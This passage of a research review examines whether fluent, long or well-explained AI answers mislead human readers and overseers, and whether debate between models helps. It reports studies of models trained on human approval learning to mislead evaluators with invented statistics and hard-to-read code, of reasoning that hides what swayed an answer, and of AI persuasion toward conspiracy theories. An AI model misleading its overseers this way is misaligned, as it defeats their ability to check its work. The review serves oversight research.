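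This is a believable account of what happens to tired reviewers, but it is weak evidence about cause. The researchers deliberately changed the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the evaluators could have done worse because the answers were more polished, because the questions were harder, or because they were tired from checking. Fluency, structure and citations also appeared together, so the study can't separate their effects.

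### Tone and distrust of machines

Not everyone is inclined to believe a machine. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of what they call the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines lack human intuition and cannot make subjective decisions. This belief should work against the other cues by making readers discount even a fluent answer.

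Liao and Sundar found that this distrust weakened as the chatbot became more conversational. Users applied the heuristic less, even when the information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a reply written for one person's exact question seems tailored to them. The finding concerns general trust in the chatbot, and does not show that users of a more conversational chatbot are worse at telling its true statements from its false ones.

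People can also learn to discount a cue. Employers on Freelancer.com, for example, put less value on tailored proposals after ChatGPT appeared, although they did not discount the tailoring enough. Participants have little chance to learn this in experiments that last fifteen minutes and give no feedback, as in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Such experiments may therefore make regular users seem more credulous than they are, at least on subjects where users later find out that an answer was wrong.

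A friendly tone can be worse than an uninformative cue, because it can lead people to choose a less accurate chatbot. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's incorrect beliefs.

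The Oxford study tested models, not readers, so it doesn't measure how many people would make that choice. It also compares warm models with other models. Someone who already uses a warm model can learn that it may be less accurate overall, but they can't tell from its tone which answers are wrong.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in the experiment with Theta had to pick one of two answers, so some who agreed with it may just have been guessing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. They designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong, then compared people with and without access to that advice.

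Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people had to ask for the advice or it appeared on the screen automatically. Participants with access were correct about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident.

The experiment can't tell us whether fluency led people to accept the wrong advice. The AI answered every question fluently, and the experiment compared its advice with no advice, rather than with the same advice in clumsy or hesitant prose. People may have followed the advice because it read well, or because they knew from experience that AI systems are usually right about such things. A one-word answer might have had much the same effect.

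The design also can't measure how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, because all the advice was wrong. A sensible person who trusts a source that is right 95% of the time will do badly in an experiment that uses only the other 5%. The experiment does show how such a person behaves when the source is wrong. Without the AI, they might have realised they didn't know the answer and looked for it elsewhere.

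When Marcoccia and colleagues used money to reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones, participants asked for the AI's advice less often and followed it less when they had it. They also answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often, so at least some of the earlier overreliance came from a lack of care rather than an inability to doubt. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI to ask.

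## Does a large volume of claims make a model more convincing than it should be?

Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the answers were no more likely to be correct. A longer text usually contains more claims, and a model can write claims much faster than a reader can check them. A large volume of claims can mean three different things:

- many claims in one answer
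- many exchanges in one conversation
- many texts that agree with each other and seem to come from different sources

More claims should sometimes persuade us more, since ten accurate and relevant facts are usually better evidence than two. But when somebody has told a model to argue for a conclusion, the number of supporting facts it lists is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the model could probably have listed as many against it.

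### Many claims

In the largest study of this question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

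The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to use a particular method, such as storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values. The most effective instruction was to present many facts and pieces of evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38).

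This is good evidence that the instruction worked, but weaker evidence that the number of claims was the reason. Nobody varied that number directly, and a model that presents more facts may also write longer or clearer replies. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, with a very wide 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate, but some of the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to concentrate on facts:

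| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. At these rates, a participant saw roughly ten inaccurate claims with that instruction and about two without it. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

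The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its persuasiveness did not change significantly, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In a separate analysis, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. False claims therefore don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones, though they may have been just as persuasive.

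Later experiments suggest that the effect of asking for facts depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use facts in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. In the second experiment, GPT-5 won over about 20 in every 100 people with the plain instruction but only 11 when told to use facts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number rose from about 17 with the plain instruction to 20 with the instruction to use facts.

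Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how heavily each of 4,790 conversations relied on named sources, evidence and numbers. These ratings were almost unrelated to how far people changed their minds. The ratings are not counts of claims, and the models in the conversations may have used more evidence with people who were harder to persuade. Still, the results are evidence against a general rule that more facts make a model more convincing.

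Both studies measured opinions on policy, where there is often no correct answer. They can show that a model persuades people, but not that people become worse at telling true statements from false ones.

### Many exchanges

A conversation persuades people more than a single message does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. The conversations averaged seven turns, but they also contained more text and let the model answer objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of exchanges.

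People would have some protection against a persuasive model if false conclusions were harder to argue for. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. A fact-checking program classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true.

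| Model | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 in the fourth experiment, across four models | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | same experiment | +16.1 | −25.3 |
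| Grok 4 | same experiment | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These models moved people towards a conspiracy theory about as well as they moved them away from one, except when the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84). However, very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory. 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

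When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually argued against it or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models mostly followed the instruction.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the share of false claims in its case for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. It also became less persuasive, partly because in 15% of conversations it did not really argue for the theory, often presenting accurate facts and ending up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% of what it had been without the instruction.

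The average number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed, at 12.6 without the accuracy instruction and 12.0 with it. This suggests that the content of the claims mattered as well as their number. But the averages combine both sides of the argument, so the model may have made fewer claims for the theories when given the instruction.

A correction more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Participants first read that the model might have used false information, and then a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the study. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against a theory also received the correction, and it preserved the effect of those arguments rather than reversing it.

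These corrections came immediately, from a system that had the full transcript. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive one. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the rebuttals and how much from the warning.

Costello and colleagues did not vary the length of the conversations, and participants sent only four or five messages on average. Their results show that a short conversation can mislead people, but not that a longer one would mislead them more.

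### Many texts that agree

A reader can also see the same claim in many places, and repetition alone can make it seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies had exaggerated the effect, it estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), somewhat less than the half a standard deviation in the older meta-analysis.

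Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked them a week later how true the statements were. Ratings kept rising with repetition, but the second exposure produced the largest increase and each further one added less. A thousand copies of a claim may therefore be only slightly more convincing than twenty.

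Hassan and Barber cite earlier studies in which repetition seems to raise belief in unfamiliar true and false statements equally. As long as people meet true and false claims equally often, repetition strengthens their truth bias, the tendency to believe claims in general, without making them worse at telling true from false. If someone uses a model to repeat mainly false claims, those claims gain more from repetition and readers' judgements will be less accurate overall.

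Obvious repetition can make a claim less convincing. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Readers tended to see the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which made them less willing to believe the claim. Someone using a model to spread a claim could avoid this by having it write a different article for each website, since readers might then take the articles for independent reports.

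Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, studied how readers respond to several answers from the same model, some of which conflict. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave a first answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

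When all the passages agreed with each other but contradicted the participant's first answer, 54 of 57 participants switched to the passages' answer. Of the 19 who had been right at first and read only wrong passages, 18 switched. Since a single passage was enough to change almost everyone's mind, the experiment can't show whether three agreeing passages are more convincing than one.

Participants were more independent when the passages conflicted. Of the 54 participants who read three passages and first disagreed with the majority, 38 switched to the majority's answer. Conflicting passages also lowered participants' opinion of the AI. After adjusting for differences such as the number of correct passages, Lee and colleagues found that conflict improved participants' answers to questions about the text when they read two passages, but not three.

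With three passages, many people seem to have trusted the answer that most of the passages gave. One participant felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". This approach was useless in the experiment, because the majority was wrong as often as it was right. If a model is usually correct, agreement among most of its answers is some evidence, although the answers are far from independent. The experiment used only one question, so other topics could give different results.

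### The cost of checking

Readers could protect themselves by checking claims, but checking a claim takes much longer than a model takes to produce it. For example, a model's answer might contain 40 claims, two of which (5%) are false, and a reader might have time to check only four, picked at random. The reader misses both errors if they are among the 36 unchecked claims, which has a probability of 36/40 × 35/39, or about 81%.

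| Claims checked (of 40) | Chance of finding at least one of the two errors |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 39 | 100% |

If each check takes three minutes, a reader needs 81 minutes to have a 90% chance of finding an error. Suppose a reader first thinks the answer is equally likely to have no errors or two. Finding no error in four checks should raise their estimate of the chance of no errors only from 50% to 55%.

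A longer answer gives a reader more chances to find an error only if the reader checks more claims. Suppose an answer has 400 claims, of which 20 are false, and the reader still checks one claim in ten. The chance of finding an error rises to about 88%, but the reader now has to check 40 claims instead of four. A reader who checks only four still has a chance of about 19%, because the share of false claims is the same.

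Extra claims can also make errors harder to find. If an answer has four claims and two are false, a reader who checks all four will find both errors. If 36 accurate claims are added, making it the 40-claim answer above, a reader who checks four claims at random will find an error only 19% of the time.

The reply works better when claims are easy to check. A reader who knows the subject can notice some errors just by reading, and each additional claim is another chance to do so. Contradictions can also reveal errors without any research, although many people still accepted wrong answers that contradicted themselves. A program can check far more claims than a person can, as Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking shows, but it makes mistakes too.

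The reader's task is also easier when the conclusion depends on a few claims that are easy to identify, because the reader can check those first, however many others there are. The task is harder when a long argument contains one flawed step that is difficult to find, which can also happen in a debate between two models.

A selection of true claims can mislead even a reader who checks every one. In each of their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In these conversations, the models that argued for conspiracy theories still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. To detect a misleading selection, a reader has to find out what the model left out.

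## Can an overseer tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right?

An overseer who reads only a model's explanation could have the same trouble judging its answer as the participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, who rated explanations of correct and wrong answers almost equally. But an overseer who approves a model's code or its summary of a contract may also know the subject and have the original documents.

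### Three questions about an explanation

An overseer might want an explanation to settle any of three questions:

- Is the answer correct?
- Is the reasoning valid, so that the answer follows from the steps?
- Is the explanation faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached the answer?

Suppose a user asks a model how many handshakes take place if 12 people each shake hands once with everyone else. The model answers 72, which is wrong. The user starts a new chat and asks again, adding that the answer might be 66. This time the model answers 66. It explains that 12 people each shake 11 hands, which makes 132, but this counts every handshake twice, so the total is 66. The answer is correct and the steps are valid, but the explanation doesn't mention the user's suggestion, even though the model got the answer wrong without it.

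The example is invented, but *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes real cases like it. The researchers took questions a model had answered wrongly and added a sentence in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer. When the model then switched to that answer, its explanation mentioned the suggestion in only three cases.

The omission does no harm in the handshake example, because an overseer can check every step, and whether the calculation is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when the overseer can't check everything. For example, a model that recommends a job applicant might list several real strengths but leave out that the user praised the applicant at the start of the chat. The list doesn't show whether the model would have recommended the applicant without the praise.

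A faithful explanation can also support a wrong answer. If a model uses the wrong population figure for Brazil and reasons correctly from it, its explanation may accurately show how it reached the wrong answer, but a reader who doesn't know the right figure won't notice the error.

### Training a model on people's approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human ratings makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers:

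- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a short program. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in the programming language Python, had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program.

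Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, one using a program that predicted people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other using a program that predicted their verdicts on arguments about passages like these. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest official tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

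| Task and training | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators' approval of the model's outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but their correctness hardly changed. The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

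Stronger truth bias can't fully explain these results, because the evaluators also got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments on length and explanations did not clearly find this. Roughly half of the reading model's answers were right, so evaluators who had only become more willing to approve everything would have been wrong about half the time at worst. An error rate of 58.5% means they approved wrong answers more often than right ones, by about 17 points. With the general preferences, they still approved right answers more often, but the gap shrank from about 18 points to about 4.

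The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes began an argument by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers defended one answer throughout and often included invented statistics or selective quotations. Contradictions had made people more careful with ChatGPT and Theta, but here training removed many contradictions without making the answers more accurate. This fits the definition of judge hacking, which is winning a judge's approval through the judge's predictable errors rather than by being right.

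The wrong programs became harder to read. Their logic was more tangled and they had fewer separate, named parts, so evaluators could not follow them and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but programs like it often failed the first test an evaluator tried. A model can therefore win approval for a wrong answer without writing fluently.

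### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports two serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that rated the model's arguments was not given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

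Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general preferences with full passages, a newer model and instructions that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose. So the original result depended on both the missing text and other features of the set-up.

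Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming experiment, but they found problems in it too. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and allowed only short programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on the performance of the evaluators, who had the full passage in the reading task and still approved about two-thirds or more of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation.

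The three-minute time limit probably mattered too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so participants only had time to search for the relevant part. The results apply best to overseers who don't have time to read all the material.

The experiment also used small models that are now old. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised evaluators' satisfaction, with more than 80% of answers receiving the top rating afterwards. In a set of shopping conversations, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements that give a false impression. This supports the view that answers can win approval without being honest, but the study didn't measure whether a careful overseer would notice the misleading language.

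The choice of training reward seems to make a large difference. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

### Well-written explanations of a forecast

An explanation can also fail to help when nobody has trained the model to persuade. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied a program that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. A standard method calculated how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, had raised or lowered each forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then turned those numbers into explanations of up to 200 words.

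The same two models were also the judges, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. They made 2,730 judgements in five experiments, based on forecasts for 60 weeks. Both groups of judges in the table had the forecast, its inputs and the calculated effect of each input. In the fourth experiment, the explanations accompanied only the earlier examples that the judges learned from.

| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
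|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same task, with a mismatched explanation as a further comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3. Predict how the forecast changes when the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Learn from earlier examples to estimate the error | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5a. Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 5b. Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

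None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant. But the estimates were imprecise, and three of the four slightly favoured the explanations, so these results don't prove that the explanations were useless.

In the first experiment, judges who saw only the forecast and its inputs had a mean confidence of 3.46 on a five-point scale when they were wrong. The mean was 3.83 for judges who also saw the calculated effects and accuracy statistics, and 3.90 for those who were given an explanation as well. The explanation's own effect on confidence was not significant (p = .62).

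The second experiment is a better test of the explanation itself. Some judges saw the right explanation for the week, and others saw one written for a different week. Mean confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. The means fit that conclusion, but both increases were small, and the increase with mismatched explanations narrowly missed significance (p = .051).

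Explanations had a mixed effect on calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. In the third experiment, judges with explanations were right 24% of the time at a confidence of 3 and 71% at a confidence of 5. Without explanations, the figures were 41% and 56%, so explanations made confidence a better indicator of accuracy. In the fourth experiment, judges tended to be less accurate when they were more confident, with or without explanations.

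The last experiment produced the clearest effect. Lukassen and colleagues distorted the inputs, for example by making past consumption look low in winter, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The explanations described the distorted inputs as if they made sense. Judges who read them caught half as many unreliable forecasts as judges who did not.

Signal detection theory gives a different view of this result. If a hit is an unreliable forecast that a judge rejects, judges without explanations had 30% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.12. Judges with explanations had 15% hits and 1.7% false alarms, or a d′ of about 1.08. The explanations seem to have made judges more willing to trust every forecast, with little change in how well they told good forecasts from bad. (The false alarm rates rest on only a few errors, so neither d′ is precise.)

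These explanations were also faithful in that they correctly described how the program had used its inputs. The fault was in the inputs, so an overseer needed to compare them with normal winter consumption.

### Does the explanation describe how the model reached its answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out important influences on the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases to questions, for example by suggesting an answer or by arranging worked examples so that the right option was always in the same place. The biases changed models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the current method of planting hints to this experiment.

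*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives a formal definition of the usual measure. It considers only questions where the model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it:

faithfulness = switched answers whose explanation credits the hint ÷ all switched answers

In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness as the share of answers switched by a hint in which the explanation credited the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. According to Young, the unfaithful explanations in that study were longer than the faithful ones, so an overseer who took length as a sign of openness would have favoured the unfaithful ones.

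Young tested 12 more recent or comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to every model. Those figures also depend on what researchers count as crediting a hint. In other work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

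Explanations were least likely to mention the influence of a "consistency" hint, which presents the suggested answer as one the model gave earlier. They mentioned it only 35.5% of the time. This is another reason for caution when a chatbot confirms its own answer in the same conversation, because the second answer may depend on the first even if the new explanation doesn't mention it.

Young counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. An overseer who reads only the final answer will therefore miss most of these admissions. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers are also usually shorter, and may omit it for that reason.

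Hint tests can underrate or overrate an explanation. A hint might make a model recalculate properly, and an explanation that omits the hint could then still describe most of the calculation. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out, a model that always credits hints may still leave out other influences or include steps that had no effect on the answer.

Models' written reasoning tended to be faithful when they needed it to do the task, according to two studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints that took some work to decode. The models usually wrote out this work even when they could have decoded the hint silently, but they hadn't been told to hide it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained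 to reason at length credited hints significantly more often than other models did.

On easier questions, the written reasoning may add little. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as another language model did after reading all of the reasoning. In such cases, much of what determines the answer is in place before the explanation begins.

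Written reasoning can still help an overseer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading it can reveal an intention to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and they recommend using it alongside other safety methods. A monitor doesn't need a complete account of how a model works to catch it writing down a plan to cheat. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

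### Does expertise help?

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant skills, practical tools and more time than the readers. They made fewer errors than the readers, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Nine of the ten programmers did worse after the model's training. About 35% of the original model's programs were correct, and training barely changed this. Someone who rejected every program would therefore have been wrong about 35% of the time, while the programmers were wrong 45.7% of the time.

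Different evaluators' verdicts on the same programs correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the programs were correct (0.49). Whether a program passed the two simplest official tests predicted approval better (0.59) than whether it was correct. Programmers who use the same shortcuts will overlook the same bugs, so a second reviewer may add little.

Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators with different levels of skill, and ten students can't represent senior engineers. Steyvers and colleagues also had few experts among their participants.

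In a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, cited by Lukassen and colleagues, professional fraud analysts were more accurate with the raw data alone than when they also had a program's score and an explanation of it. Those explanations showed which inputs had affected the score and were not fluent prose from a language model. But the result suggests that experienced specialists can do worse with an explanation than with the evidence alone.

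Expertise should help most when it lets overseers check something independently. An engineer who tests unusual inputs or an accountant who recalculates a total doesn't have to rely on how the explanation reads. A specialist who only skims the argument for familiar terms may gain much less.

### When an explanation makes errors easier to find

The best argument for explanations is that they give overseers something to check. If a model gives only the total cost of a loan, £14,300, a customer can't tell where the figure came from. If it also shows the interest rate, the number of payments and the calculation, the customer may notice that it used the wrong rate. Even the contradictions in Theta's explanations were useful, because they exposed mistakes that a bare answer would have hidden.

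The steps are more useful when an overseer can easily spot a bad one. In the following invented example, half the solutions are wrong, and each wrong solution has exactly one bad step. The overseer checks every step, wrongly objects to 2% of the good ones, and rejects any solution containing a step they object to.

| Steps in the solution | Chance of spotting the bad step | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions accepted | Correct verdicts |
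|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 82% | 74% |
| 40 | 60% | 82% | 45% | 63% |
| 10 | 20% | 33% | 82% | 58% |

An overseer who saw only the answer would have to guess and would be right half the time, so seeing the steps helps in all three cases. The steps help less when the solution is long, because the overseer raises more false objections, and when the solution is short but the error is well hidden. Training a model to win approval can make the bad step harder to spot, as seems to have happened with the reading model's arguments. Developers can also try to make it easier to spot.

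In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the small model accepted. They reasoned that a solution clear enough for the small model should also be clear to a person.

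They also trained the larger model to play a "sneaky" role, rewarding it for wrong solutions that the small model accepted. This gave the small model harder errors to learn from. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at checking the sneaky ones. The method therefore makes honest solutions easier to check, but it doesn't make a clear solution trustworthy when the overseer doesn't know what the model's training rewarded. School mathematics also has known answers, which developers will often lack on the tasks where they most need overseers' help.

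Other training aims to make explanations faithful instead. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewarded models for mentioning things that had influenced their answers, such as a user's stated opinion, which the models had rarely admitted before. The explanations became shorter and more faithful, and they did not simply copy more of the user's text. Users who read such an admission can tell that the model's agreement isn't independent support for their opinion, though the admission doesn't show whether the answer is right.

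## Does a debate between two models protect the human judge?

An overseer who can't find the bad step in an explanation could ask another model to look for it. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker model.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a procedure with five steps:

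1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each model gives an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most that was true and useful.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and each model learns from the verdicts how to win more often.

The procedure is mainly a way to train models. After training, a user needs only the answer from the second step.

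"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second model replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport or know about the express service, because each model had a reason to mention what the other left out.

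Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and both models will do best by being honest. They present the claim as a hypothesis to test experimentally, and it may hold for only some questions.

A short debate can in principle settle a question that is too big for the judge to check alone. In this adaptation of their example about counting prime numbers, one model, Alice, gives a false total for a ledger of 1,024 entries. The other, Bob, asks her for the totals of the two halves. If these don't add up to her first figure, the judge can see the contradiction. If they do, at least one of them must be false, and Bob asks her to split that half in the same way. If her totals keep adding up, they reach a single entry after ten rounds, and the judge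 compares it with the receipt. A ledger of a million entries would take about twenty rounds.

The mathematical version of debate describes the judge as a function H that can check simple statements quickly. H(q, x) = 1 means that the judge accepts statement x in answer to question q. A model arguing alone needs only one x that the judge accepts. If an opponent can reply, the model needs an x that the judge still accepts after any reply y, so that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Each further turn adds another such condition and lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the models play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

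The proof assumes that the judge handles the small final question correctly. It doesn't show what happens when people judge by length or fluency.

### What an opponent can expose

People usually accepted Theta's wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves. In a debate, the opposing model could point out the contradiction, such as population figures that don't support the claim about Brazil, so the reader wouldn't have to notice it alone.

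An opponent can also ask questions the first model has not prepared for, as a good interviewer does with a suspect. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player can then ask why there is no green just above or below it, so each new lie has to fit more of the picture.

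Their only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits and a program as the judge. Two players argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The judge saw six pixels in all. From six random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar didn't. With four pixels, this requirement made a larger difference, raising the honest player's wins from 59.7% to 85.2%.

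Early commitment also helps expose human liars when an interviewer holds back the evidence. In both cases, the benefit depends on having something outside the story to check it against. In the ledger example, Alice could invent totals that add up, and only the receipt would expose her.

### Obfuscated arguments

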